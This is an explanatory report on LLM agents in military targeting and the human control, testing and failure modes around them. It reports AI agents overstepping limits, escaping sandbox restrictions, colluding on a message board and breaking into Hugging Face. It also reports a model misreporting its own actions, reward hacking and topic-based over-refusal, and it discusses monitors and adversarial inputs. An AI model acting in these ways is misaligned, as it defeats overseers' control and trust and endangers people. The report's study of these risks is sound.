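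The person also has to understand the system well enough to predict what it will do. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes scoring this predictability from 0 to 1. A system scores 0 if its users can't tell how it will choose targets, and 1 if they could list every possible target beforehand. The scale extends easily to physical weapons. A drone sent to destroy one identified truck would score close to 1, and an orchestrator told to deal with whatever threatens a convoy would score close to 0. The paper also requires more human control the more civilian the target is.

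The person needs time to compare the picture with the intelligence and perhaps ask a question. In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro's requirement that whoever decides to use lethal force have enough time to deliberate and be trained, informed and accountable for the result.

Human control requires the authority to refuse an attack, which is easy to overlook. A soldier may hold fire out of mercy even when the law would allow an attack. Programmers could make a drone hold fire when it detects a white flag, but SIPRI points out that the weapon would still lack a person's ability to adapt to the circumstances. An officer's authority to refuse also depends on the organisation. If an officer has to justify every refusal in writing but can approve an attack with one click, refusals will probably be rare.

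Finally, the person needs a way to stop the attack, and the command has to reach the weapon in time. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* says that, under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon should also break off or seek further input if it can't complete an attack as its operators intended.

Human control requires several things, and more of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. An officer who had an hour to study the database entry for the school in Minab would have gained little from that time without a recent satellite image.

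### Approval, supervision and limits set in advance

A person is "in the loop" if they must approve each strike, and "on the loop" if they supervise the system and can veto its strikes. A third option is to set limits before launch on where, when and what the system may attack, and then not intervene. The main difference is that if the person does nothing, no strike happens under the first arrangement, but strikes can go ahead under the other two.

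| Form of control | If the person does nothing | What the person can judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each strike | No strike | The particular target, as the software presents it | Takes time for every strike and needs a radio link |
| Supervision with a veto | The strike goes ahead | The particular target, if the picture arrives in time | An overloaded supervisor or a jammed link lets strikes through |
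| Limits set before launch | Any strike within the limits goes ahead | The area, the period and the type of target | The situation may change after launch |

Supervision with a veto already works fairly well for some weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that almost all autonomous weapons in use have a human supervisor who can intervene, and that many stay in one place. A supervisor on a warship has only seconds to stop a gun like Phalanx, but few civilian objects look like an incoming missile. A few seconds would be much less adequate for a weapon over a road used by both army and delivery trucks.

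Limits set in advance require the commander to make one large judgment instead of many small ones. In the ICRC's reading of the law, the commander has to make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. For a two-kilometre square of road and farmland over the next half hour, a commander could plausibly do this by asking about bus timetables, ambulance routes and the farmer's habits. If the square were 20 kilometres a side and the search lasted ten hours, the weapon would cover 100 times as much ground for 20 times as long, and nobody could go through all the possibilities.

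The ICRC wants strict limits on what types of target autonomous weapons can attack, how long and over what area they can operate, and how many strikes they can make. It would allow their use only where no civilians are present. Even within these limits, it wants people to supervise the weapons effectively and be able to deactivate them. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose behaviour users can't sufficiently predict or explain.

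People can exercise control over a weapon before they release it. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) gives the example of an expert archer who senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull. The archer has control even though nobody can call the arrow back. But an arrow is in the air for only a few seconds and doesn't pick its own target, so the comparison gets weaker the longer a weapon searches and the more it decides.

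### One operator with 20 vehicles

Suppose one operator is responsible for 20 vehicles, and each needs a decision every 10 minutes. The operator then has 30 seconds per decision on average. In that time they have to recall what the vehicle is doing, look at its picture, read the software's explanation, check for bystanders and answer. They would make 120 decisions an hour, or 960 in an eight-hour shift without a break.

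Thirty seconds is also the best case, because it assumes that requests arrive at perfectly regular intervals. Real requests would bunch together, for instance when several vehicles meet the same enemy unit. If requests arrive at random and each takes s seconds to answer, the average wait before the operator looks at one is

W = ρs / (2(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. With 20 seconds per decision, the operator is busy two-thirds of the time and the average wait is 20 seconds. With 27 seconds per decision, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the average wait jumps to about two minutes. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in that time.

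This backlog delays strikes if the operator must approve each one. If strikes instead go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, any strike that waits longer than its veto window will proceed before the operator has looked at it. A commander who switches from approval to a veto to clear the backlog would therefore give up control when the operator is busiest.

If a proper check takes two minutes, one operator can handle only five vehicles, so 20 vehicles would need four operators. That would cancel much of the reduction in staff that makes drone groups attractive. Fatigue adds to the problem. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) notes that even drone pilots far from the battlefield suffer from exhaustion and cognitive overload, which slow their reactions and cause mistakes.

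Letting the agent handle routine matters would give the operator more time for decisions about strikes. If only one decision in ten concerns a strike, the operator has five minutes for each strike decision. But someone or something has to define what is routine. An ordinary program can enforce a rule that the agent must ask before it releases a weapon. Flying a drone low over a farm for a better view is harder to classify, because it might be routine or the first step of an attack.

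### Automation bias

People under time pressure may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Direct evidence from armed forces is scarce, and the best comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had been to university.

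Cadets and members of the public had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong and participants could have checked the picture themselves, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task.

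This result is encouraging about the cadets, although the study can't show that their training caused it. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way (8.5% versus 4.6%). The label had no connection with whether the advice was correct, so the cadets were relying on an assurance they couldn't check, though Kahn and colleagues see their trust as well placed. If an army overstated how well it had tested a system, its officers might defer to the system for the same reason.

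The study also classes about 45% of the trials in each group as rejections of correct advice. That figure probably overstates distrust of AI, because the totals are about as large as the number of easier trials with AI advice and so seem to count people who already had the right answer and kept it. Rejecting a machine's correct advice can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after, by their account, its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification.

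Other studies suggest that automation bias depends heavily on who is doing the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work. Targeting officers are experts with much at stake, but they may have less time than the people in those studies, and often no reference picture to check against.

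Better software can make the problem worse. In earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. If a system's recommendations are wrong 10% of the time and officers catch 80% of the mistakes, two strikes in 100 are mistaken. If a better system is wrong only 2% of the time, but officers trust it more and catch only 40% of its mistakes, mistaken strikes fall to 1.2 in 100. Civilians are safer, but the officers now prevent fewer than one mistaken strike per 100 instead of eight, so a promise that a human approves every strike offers much less protection than before.

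An organisation can also build overreliance into its rules. Kahn and colleagues point to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders chose to accept when Lavender flagged suspects. They think early reports that officers had only seconds to check each suspect were probably wrong. More careful officers could not have fully corrected for a confidence threshold that was set too low.

### The argument that agents displace judgment

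Davidovic goes further and argues that some LLM agents leave so little room for judgment that an approval step can't restore it. Her claim is limited to agents that combine intelligence and manage battles in lethal operations. She accepts that people can still reduce the risks of simpler tools, such as object recognition on one-way attack drones. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Any justified use of AI in the kill chain needs some form of human judgment. States and scholars disagree about the form, but nearly all of them require it, including the negotiators in Geneva, whose draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control".
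2. At a minimum, a person's judgment must be a key part of the explanation of why an attack happened, and of its justification.
3. The way a force combines and analyses intelligence largely determines which target it strikes.
4. When LLM agents do that work, initiative and interpretation pass from people to the agents.
5. So people's judgment no longer does enough to explain the attack, and using agents for this work fails the minimum.

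The fourth premise carries most of the weight. It rests on the same four features that make agents useful for this work.

The first is initiative. An agent that determines when it has enough data also determines when to consult a person. If tree shade once changed a vehicle's apparent colour, the agent might accept a poorer match the next time without asking anyone. Programmers can write a rule for when it must ask, but if an LLM interprets the rule, the agent still partly determines when it applies.

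Interpretation makes the agent's findings hard to trace because nobody can fully reconstruct how an LLM combined the reports. Goal-directedness changes what the commander asked for. Given an order to keep control of the airspace over a sector, the agent breaks it into smaller goals that the commander did not choose, and reprioritizes them as the situation develops. Dynamic memory, the agent's running record of earlier events, may leave an officer unable to tell a well-founded recommendation from a mistake.

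One of three objections Davidovic considers is that developers and testers exercise judgment before anyone uses the system. She agrees that people needn't decide every step, but thinks this judgment is too remote. An agent that rewrites its own sub-goals may do something that neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's can explain.

She takes human supervision more seriously, but replies that an agent processes far too much for a person to follow, so another AI would have to monitor it. The human would then be judging whether the monitoring works rather than whether the truck is military.

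The last objection is that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that the accused was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor files the charge. The missing video does far more to explain why an innocent person was charged than the prosecutor's decision to file it.

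The analogy fits an officer who sees three options that an agent has drawn from thousands of reports. But human staff filter information too, and no general reads every intercepted message. Davidovic could reply that staff have at least judged each piece of evidence they filter out or pass on, while perhaps no person has judged what an agent filters. This seems right, but the loss of judgment is then a matter of degree. A prosecutor can still decide well if the police officer hands over the alibi with everything else. Designers could likewise require an agent to list the evidence against each target, and analysts could check a sample of the reports it discarded.

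So the fourth premise is partly a prediction about how armies will build and use these systems. It is plausible because checking takes up the time that armies hope agents will save. But nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much people still contribute when working with such an agent.

She sees two options. One is to ban LLM agents from combining intelligence and managing battles, which she rejects as unrealistic because such agents are already coming into use. The other is to stop treating human judgment as the main safeguard wherever it can't work. In that case she wants better testing, including of people and agents working together, and strong oversight with some parts that no LLM interprets. She also wants limits on how far removed a person's judgment may be from the outcome. This second option is a way to reduce the harm from agents she expects to be used anyway, but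 it doesn't make their use justified under her own first premise.

### Whether limits set in advance can answer the argument

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a way for commanders to exercise judgment before an operation begins. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later can't decide for themselves. A commander would prepare an "advance control directive" with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would rehearse the operation in simulation, slowing down events too fast for people to follow and speeding up those too slow to hold anyone's attention. The directive would then set out what the system may and may not do. Medical directives carry more legal weight when patients were well informed and had discussed their choices with doctors, and Devitt expects something similar to hold for commanders.

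Suppose a commander lets an agent direct drones against armoured vehicles on an evacuated two-kilometre stretch of the front for half an hour. The agent attacks one vehicle and not another, and nobody can reconstruct why. The commander's judgment still explains why the agent attacked an armoured vehicle there, and it justifies the attack if any such vehicle there was a lawful target. That would seem to meet Davidovic's minimum. A poor choice between the two might waste a drone, but it wouldn't make the strike unlawful.

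This works only if an ordinary program enforces the limits, because an LLM could interpret them loosely. The limits must also refer to things a sensor can detect, such as an armoured vehicle, and the commander needs independent evidence that the area is empty. If the only evidence is an agent's report that the villagers have left, the commander is relying on the same analysis that Davidovic objects to.

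Limits of this kind give people much less control over an agent that studies intelligence and proposes targets. A commander can restrict a drone to a set area but has no obvious way to restrict the conclusions an agent draws from thousands of reports. The ICRC's paper explicitly excludes software that only supports human decisions, so its proposed limits wouldn't apply to many of the agents that worry Davidovic most. Her argument is therefore stronger against an agent that proposes targets for people to approve than against one that directs drones within tight limits.

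Every limit also takes away some of the adaptability that makes agents attractive to militaries. Devitt recalls that a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster at Goose Green, in the Falklands War, because it left commanders too little room to adapt. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems will be predictable enough for a directive to work, and concedes that a directive may not fully explain behaviour that nobody anticipated.

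### Measuring control during a mission

A directive can't show whether people still control an agent an hour into a mission. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes measuring control continuously. It describes six ways people can lose control of military agents and suggests a measure for each. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| What goes wrong | Example | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
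| The agent interprets an order differently from the operator | Told to watch a truck, it follows the truck out of the permitted area | How closely its interpretations match the intended meanings |
| It accepts a correction but barely changes course | It acknowledges an order to leave a target but keeps a camera on it | Actual change in behaviour divided by the intended change |
| Its own assessment outweighs the operator's | It still treats a building as a depot after the operator identifies it as a school | The largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's |
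| Small steps add up to something nobody can undo | A series of short moves leaves a drone without enough power to return | A running total of "irreversibility" scores, checked against a budget |
| The operator's picture falls out of date | The operator corrects a plan that the agent has already replaced | Time since the last confirmed update |
| Loss of control spreads through a group | Drones treat a faulty drone as a threat and become harder to correct | Share of agents that respond and behave as ordered |

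Each of the six measures becomes a number between 0 and 1, and the lowest is the overall Control Quality Score. When the score is between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander adds checks. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, they have to suspend attacks and get explicit authorisation for each action, and below 0.2 they return to base, hold position or shut down. A separate program enforces these restrictions so that an agent can't plan its way around them.

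Sahoo illustrates the idea with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. An enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target, and after 23 minutes the score has dropped from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the target. One acknowledges the order but redirects only 40% of its sensor time, and the score falls to 0.58, which limits the drones to reversible actions. The commander resets part of that drone's stored assessments, and by minute 45 the score is back up to 0.86. The example shows how the rules fit together, but Sahoo chose the numbers and acknowledges that the measures still need calibration against real systems.

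The correction measure looks the most practical. An army could send an agent small, harmless orders during a mission and compare its responses with the orders. Scoring an agent's interpretation of an order would be much harder, because the framework requires a number for the difference between two meanings but leaves open how to calculate it.

The irreversibility budget can limit how much an agent does between approvals, but a commander who wants to approve every strike needs a separate rule. Authorising a weapon release counts as 1, the maximum for a single action. If armed drones had the budget of 5 that each drone has in the example, one agent could authorise three releases before its score fell to 0.4 and the framework restricted it to reversible actions. Even a budget of 1 would allow the first release, because the running total counts only actions already taken.

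An enemy could also attack the score by feeding in odd data or making healthy drones look faulty. This could trigger the restrictions and ground the group without the enemy touching any of the drones. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them.

Automation bias can hide a loss of control. The framework treats a gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's as a sign of lost control, so an operator who believes whatever the agent reports would get a perfect score on that measure. One remedy is to make operators record their own assessment before they see the agent's, as the West Point cadets did, but an operator with 20 vehicles and 30 seconds per decision would hardly have time.

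## How agents misread orders, exceed them or are deceived

An operator with 30 seconds per decision will miss many of an agent's mistakes. The agent can misread an order, exceed it, act on false information, or pass its errors to other agents. No army or company appears to have published failure rates for an LLM agent that directs weapons. The available evidence comes from simulated wars, written tests and accidents with commercial agents, none of which closely resembles a drone strike.

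### Misreading an order

Scout's order left the software to work out which blue truck to attack. The verb in an order can also be ambiguous. "Secure the bridge" could mean guarding it or driving off the troops who hold it. An LLM uses whichever interpretation is most probable given its training and input text.

An agent will usually read its orders correctly. When it misreads them, it builds its plan on the mistake, and each later step follows the plan. A drone that was meant only to watch a bridge could find, identify and hit a vehicle on it without any technical fault.

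Sahoo points out that an agent may also reinterpret its instructions at every step of a mission, based on what it has just learned. An agent ordered to keep a road open might at first report obstacles and later, after news of an ambush, attack parked cars, even though the commander had approved only the original plan.

### Tests of LLMs in military decisions

Commanders rarely repeat the law of armed conflict in an order, so an agent has to apply it without a reminder. LLMs answer questions about the rules fairly accurately. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at 95.4%, and the weakest model scored 81.1%.

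Random guessing would score about 33%, but some of the questions are easy. One describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. Its two wrong answers are that any civilian death makes an attack unlawful and that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. Someone with no legal training could probably rule out both.

GPT-4o did much worse when it had to choose targets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six invented countries in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. In each of 14 turns, every country could take up to three actions from a list of 30. Half the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian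 targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

Drinkall used two measures of legal risk. The number of strikes on civilian targets shows how often a model broke a clear legal rule, and the number of strikes on dual-use targets shows how often it chose attacks whose legality depends on the circumstances. Drinkall measured civilian harm by the average expected deaths per dual-use or civilian strike and by the deadliest such strike in each simulation. The expected deaths for each type of target were estimated using three real attacks, which gave 5 for a bridge and 221 for a residential area.

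| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.5 | 16.8 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

All three models attacked targets that the list described as civilian, and the expected deaths per strike rose as the conflicts went on. On average, LLaMA-3.1's deadliest strike had the highest expected death toll. The number of civilian strikes did not clearly vary by region, and the only statistically significant difference in that number between models was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

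The models mostly avoided civilian targets. Six countries with three actions a turn could take 252 actions in a simulation. If they had chosen at random, about 42 of those would have been strikes on civilians, but even LLaMA-3.1 averaged fewer than four. Simulations with any civilian strikes had about five on average, so a model that had struck civilians once often did so again.

Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because half the actions on their list were strikes. The study also has no human players for comparison. The models are now old, and nobody had adapted them for military use. They played governments choosing among kinds of target, which is quite different from an orchestrator deciding which truck to attack.

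*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of newer models. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked them what to do. Military lawyers had written checklists for legal problems such as human shields and troops stationed beside protected buildings. When a legal limit applied, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5%, and the weakest of the six large models about 76%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, followed by attacks on protected sites.

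Three LLMs graded the answers, and all three were also being tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, each agreed with human experts 85% to 93% of the time. The grading errors could therefore be about as large as the gap between Claude's result and a perfect score, and small differences between the best models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

The results for small models are more worrying. Three models that could run on a laptop complied only 31% to 38.5% of the time, and they often proposed strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these are protected. When Li and colleagues stored each parameter with less precision, as developers may do to fit a model onto a drone, compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%. However, these models have about 3 to 4 billion parameters, while those on Scout's machines have around 10 billion. Their plans were also so poor in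 general that the low scores may have little to do with the law in particular.

Li and colleagues think most violations happened because the model did not recognise that a legal limit applied. Models that mentioned more of the limits broke fewer of them, although a better model would probably do both anyway. Failure to recognise a limit can't explain Drinkall's results, because the list named the hospital.

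### Going beyond an order

An agent can also understand an order correctly and then exceed it. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and the program that gives the reward may check only the result, not how the agent achieved it. Training can then reinforce shortcuts that nobody wanted, a problem called reward hacking. In an older case, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race.

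A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work alone and offline. They found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

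OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, of the tens of thousands of agents in the test, about 1,200 had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of those had joined the attack. METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI agents, warned that some activity was missing from its data and that it had used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the rest.

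The trouble began mostly with tasks that the agents could not complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they carried on because they had misjudged how the test would score them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, but the attack did not improve their scores.

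An agent can state a limit correctly in its reasoning and still break it, so a commander can't assume that an agent that restates the rules of engagement will follow them. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and METR describes agents that joined after noting that it was outside their task. A month before these reports, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating, but the published reasoning makes this hard to believe of all of them.

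In September OpenAI cancelled the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the decision, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays a Reuters report. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Inaccurate accounts may be the most dangerous of these faults in a weapon, because a commander who is falsely told that a drone has turned back won't try to stop it.

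A newer model may be better or worse than the last at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, the version it did release, does this better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But the next version was less reliable, so an army that wants each new model in use within 30 days can't assume that it will respect limits as well as the last one.

### What carries over to weapons

The pressure to complete an impossible task carries over most directly to military agents. An agent ordered to destroy a truck that has driven away is in much the same situation as the agents in OpenAI's test. Training that rewards an agent only for destroying trucks would favour attacking a different truck over reporting failure.

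The rates in OpenAI's test do not carry over to military agents. OpenAI's agents could write and run their own code, the most active ones used an enormous amount of computing, and the test told them to look for security flaws. A small model on a drone has a short list of flight commands and a few minutes of battery, so it could hardly break into a company's servers. An orchestrator in a data centre, with many tools and a long mission, is much closer to the agents in the test.

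OpenAI also ran the test without many of the protections in its public products. It later measured how often the model attacked infrastructure and found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. This is encouraging for customers who use the model through OpenAI, but a weapons company that takes an open-weight model gets none of these protections and has to build its own.

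### False inputs and compromised software

An enemy could deceive an LLM agent such as Fury with misleading text as well as traditional decoys, because nothing inside the model strictly separates instructions from information. As Sahoo describes it, the commander's order is still genuine, but the enemy has influenced how the agent interprets it.

Li and colleagues tested how well models handle missing and contradictory information, but did not test hidden instructions. With complete information, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for the tactical quality of its decisions. Removing 40% of the information lowered the score to 0.74, and replacing the same share with contradictory reports lowered it to 0.48. Models tended to pick one version and ignore the conflict. When more than 40% of the information was missing, they often based the whole decision on whatever was left, such as the number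 of troops on each side.

A human staff officer who received two contradictory reports would probably ask for a third. The models in the test had only a written briefing, but a fielded agent could send a drone to look. The drone would help only if the agent recognised that the reports conflict, and an enemy who controls several sources could prevent this by making the reports agree.

An enemy could also tamper with the software. An orchestrator depends on maps, updates and descriptions of each machine's commands, and altering any of these could affect every drone that uses it. The operator might see nothing unusual, because the screen may draw on the same altered data.

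AI may make such attacks easier. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it gets from someone else. The tests were simulations and did not involve military systems. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar hacking abilities soon.

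### Errors that spread between agents

When agents cooperate, one agent's output becomes another's input. Suppose a drone reports that a truck is "possibly" carrying shells. The orchestrator summarises this as "ammunition truck" and includes that label in its instructions to a second drone, whose model is swayed by the label and confirms it. The commander sees two reports that agree, although both depend on the first drone's guess.

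Relying on the same report can destroy the benefit of using several drones to check one another. If five drones each misidentify a truck 2% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is only about 1 in 13,000. If all five rely on one report that is wrong 2% of the time, the chance is 1 in 50. An army that counted the drones' votes without checking whether they shared a source would greatly underestimate the risk of error.

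Agents can also give each other permission that they have no right to give. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent paused because its next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Armed drones operating in a group could accept a message like that in place of a commander's approval unless their software checks who sent it.

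The influence was strong, but some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. This is some evidence that training can make agents resist their peers. But a group in which most members behave well can still do harm, because a single drone that accepts a false "GO" can cause a wrongful strike.

Under Sahoo's proposal, a drone that detects strange behaviour in another would have to alert an operator instead of reacting by itself. The group would also share a limit on irreversible actions. In his hypothetical mission, each of the eight drones can take up to 5 such actions, but the group can take no more than 25 in total.

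### How small errors add up over a mission

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes can fail often over a whole mission. Suppose a strike takes ten steps: interpret the order, choose a drone, plan the route, reach the area, find a truck, match it to the order, check for bystanders, get approval, attack and report. If each step is 98% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

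0.98^10 ≈ 0.82.

About 18% of missions would therefore have at least one error. That share would rise to 33% with 20 steps and 64% with 50. For 95% of ten-step missions to be free of errors, each step would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

Real errors are not independent. Fog could spoil the search, the match and the check for bystanders in the same mission. If errors bunch together in this way, more missions will have none. At the extreme, if the ten steps in a mission always all failed or all succeeded, 98% of missions would succeed. The clusters in Drinkall's simulations suggest that LLM errors do bunch together. Fewer missions would then go wrong, but the failures might be more serious.

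The outcome also depends on whether the system detects an error and stops. In the ten-step mission, 183 of every 1,000 missions are faulty, and all of them continue if the system detects nothing. If it detects 90% of errors and stops each time, about 166 end early and only about 17 continue. Engineers may find it easier to improve detection than to make every step almost perfect, particularly the interpretation of an order, where there may be no single correct answer.

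### Developers' safeguards

Developers mainly respond by limiting what an agent can do, so that its mistakes cause less harm. They can give each agent only the tools its task needs. An agent that searches for trucks needs a camera and flight commands, but not a command that releases a weapon. But a tool may allow more than its designers realise. For example, OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through a service meant only for installing software.

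A simpler safeguard is a geographic limit, which Scout says it can set for its attack drones. The limit works whether the agent misread its order, exceeded it or received false information. However, it depends on an accurate map and an accurate position for the drone, and it does not protect a civilian truck inside the area.

Fixed rules outside the model, like the restrictions in Sahoo's framework, can cover more than location. A separate program could block every weapon release that lacks a person's approval for that target. It can check that the approval is genuine, but not whether the person was right to give it.

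A model's own refusals are a poor substitute for such rules. Johns and colleagues found that words such as "engage" seemed to make some models refuse legitimate questions about rules of engagement. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the equally violent scenarios set in the former Soviet states. These refusals depended more on the topic than on whether an attack was lawful.

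Training and instructions can help somewhat. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising an impossible task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and is training them to distrust unauthorised instructions. Li and colleagues found that reasoning step by step before answering raised models' compliance with the law by an average of 3.8 percentage points. They suggest telling a model to list three legal limits before it recommends an attack. This would take almost no effort but would still leave many violations.

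Developers can also use a second AI system to monitor an agent's reasoning. OpenAI says its monitors were not running during the July test, and that if they had been, they would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. But people also have to act on an alarm, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs.

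When another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The Swedish test drone went from launch to strike in less than six minutes. A monitor on a weapon would therefore have to stop the attack automatically.

Every safeguard that makes an agent stop more readily also makes it fail more missions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model became better at finishing difficult tasks as it became worse at staying within its limits, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems finds it hard to balance the two. Armies face the same choice when an enemy jams a drone's radio link. They could let the drone keep searching but forbid it to attack, which would prevent some wrongful strikes but give up the main military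 advantage of on-board target selection.

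## How such systems are tested

Fixed rules and monitors limit the harm an agent can do, but an army still has to find out how often the whole system fails. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives instructions for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. It concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples, such as a vision model that recognises trucks.

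As issued in December 2024, the manual excludes the newest parts of systems like Scout's: generative AI, which includes LLMs, and reinforcement learning, which Scout uses to improve its driving model. The department promised to update the manual once test procedures for these technologies mature. Testers can still apply its general methods to an agent, but the manual doesn't require them to.

### From software tests to monitoring in the field

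Testing starts with the model on its own. Developers adjust it with training data, tune it with validation data and check it on a test set that they share with the military's testers. The testers also keep an independent set that the developers never see. This set has to include unfamiliar examples and allow for faulty inputs, so a model that does well only on pictures resembling its training data should do badly on it.

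Software tests cost little to repeat on 100,000 pictures, so they are the best way to measure how many targets a vision model misses and how often it raises false alarms. The written scenarios that Li and colleagues gave to LLMs are also software tests. But good results may not carry over to flight, where the camera shakes, and labelling a target correctly is only one step towards a correct strike. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate with its performance in operations.

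In simulation, the software controls a virtual drone. Testers can stage events that would be too dangerous or too rare to test on a range, such as a child walking up to the truck just as the radio link fails, and repeat them thousands of times. But a simulation can't test conditions its programmers left out. If simulated snow never sticks to the camera lens, testers can't learn how the system handles a snow-covered lens, however many runs succeed. The manual therefore requires testers to check how faithfully a simulation represents the system and its surroundings.

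Engineers then run the software on the real computer and the real machine, usually without explosives. This can expose an overheating processor, a slow radio or a model that got worse when developers shrank it to fit the computer, as happened in Li and colleagues' tests. Under the manual, testers should consider this effect. Trials with hardware can't show how the system copes with an enemy or what the weapon does to a target.

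A live trial on a range tests the whole chain, from the order to the explosion, in real weather. Live trials are expensive, so there are few of them. The staff choose the targets and keep people well away for safety, so a live trial can't test whether a drone would hold fire for a real bystander, which is one of the things an army most needs to know.

In operational tests, soldiers use the system as they would in war, against other troops who play the enemy. Testers measure how much work it creates, how often it does something unintended, and whether users can predict its actions and react when it behaves unexpectedly. They could also insert wrong recommendations and count how many the operators catch. That would measure automation bias directly, though participants who know it is an exercise may be more or less careful than in combat.

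Monitoring continues after the army fields the system. It can detect data drift, a change in the inputs that makes the model's training less relevant, for example when trees lose their leaves or the enemy switches to new camouflage. The manual lists examples of measures that testers should support, including automatic alerts, a way to disengage the system and a return to an earlier version. Monitoring provides the most realistic evidence, but it counts only the failures that somebody notices, and a drone that explodes destroys any recording it has not already sent. Monitoring also detects a wrongful strike only after the victims are dead.

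### Why agents are harder to test

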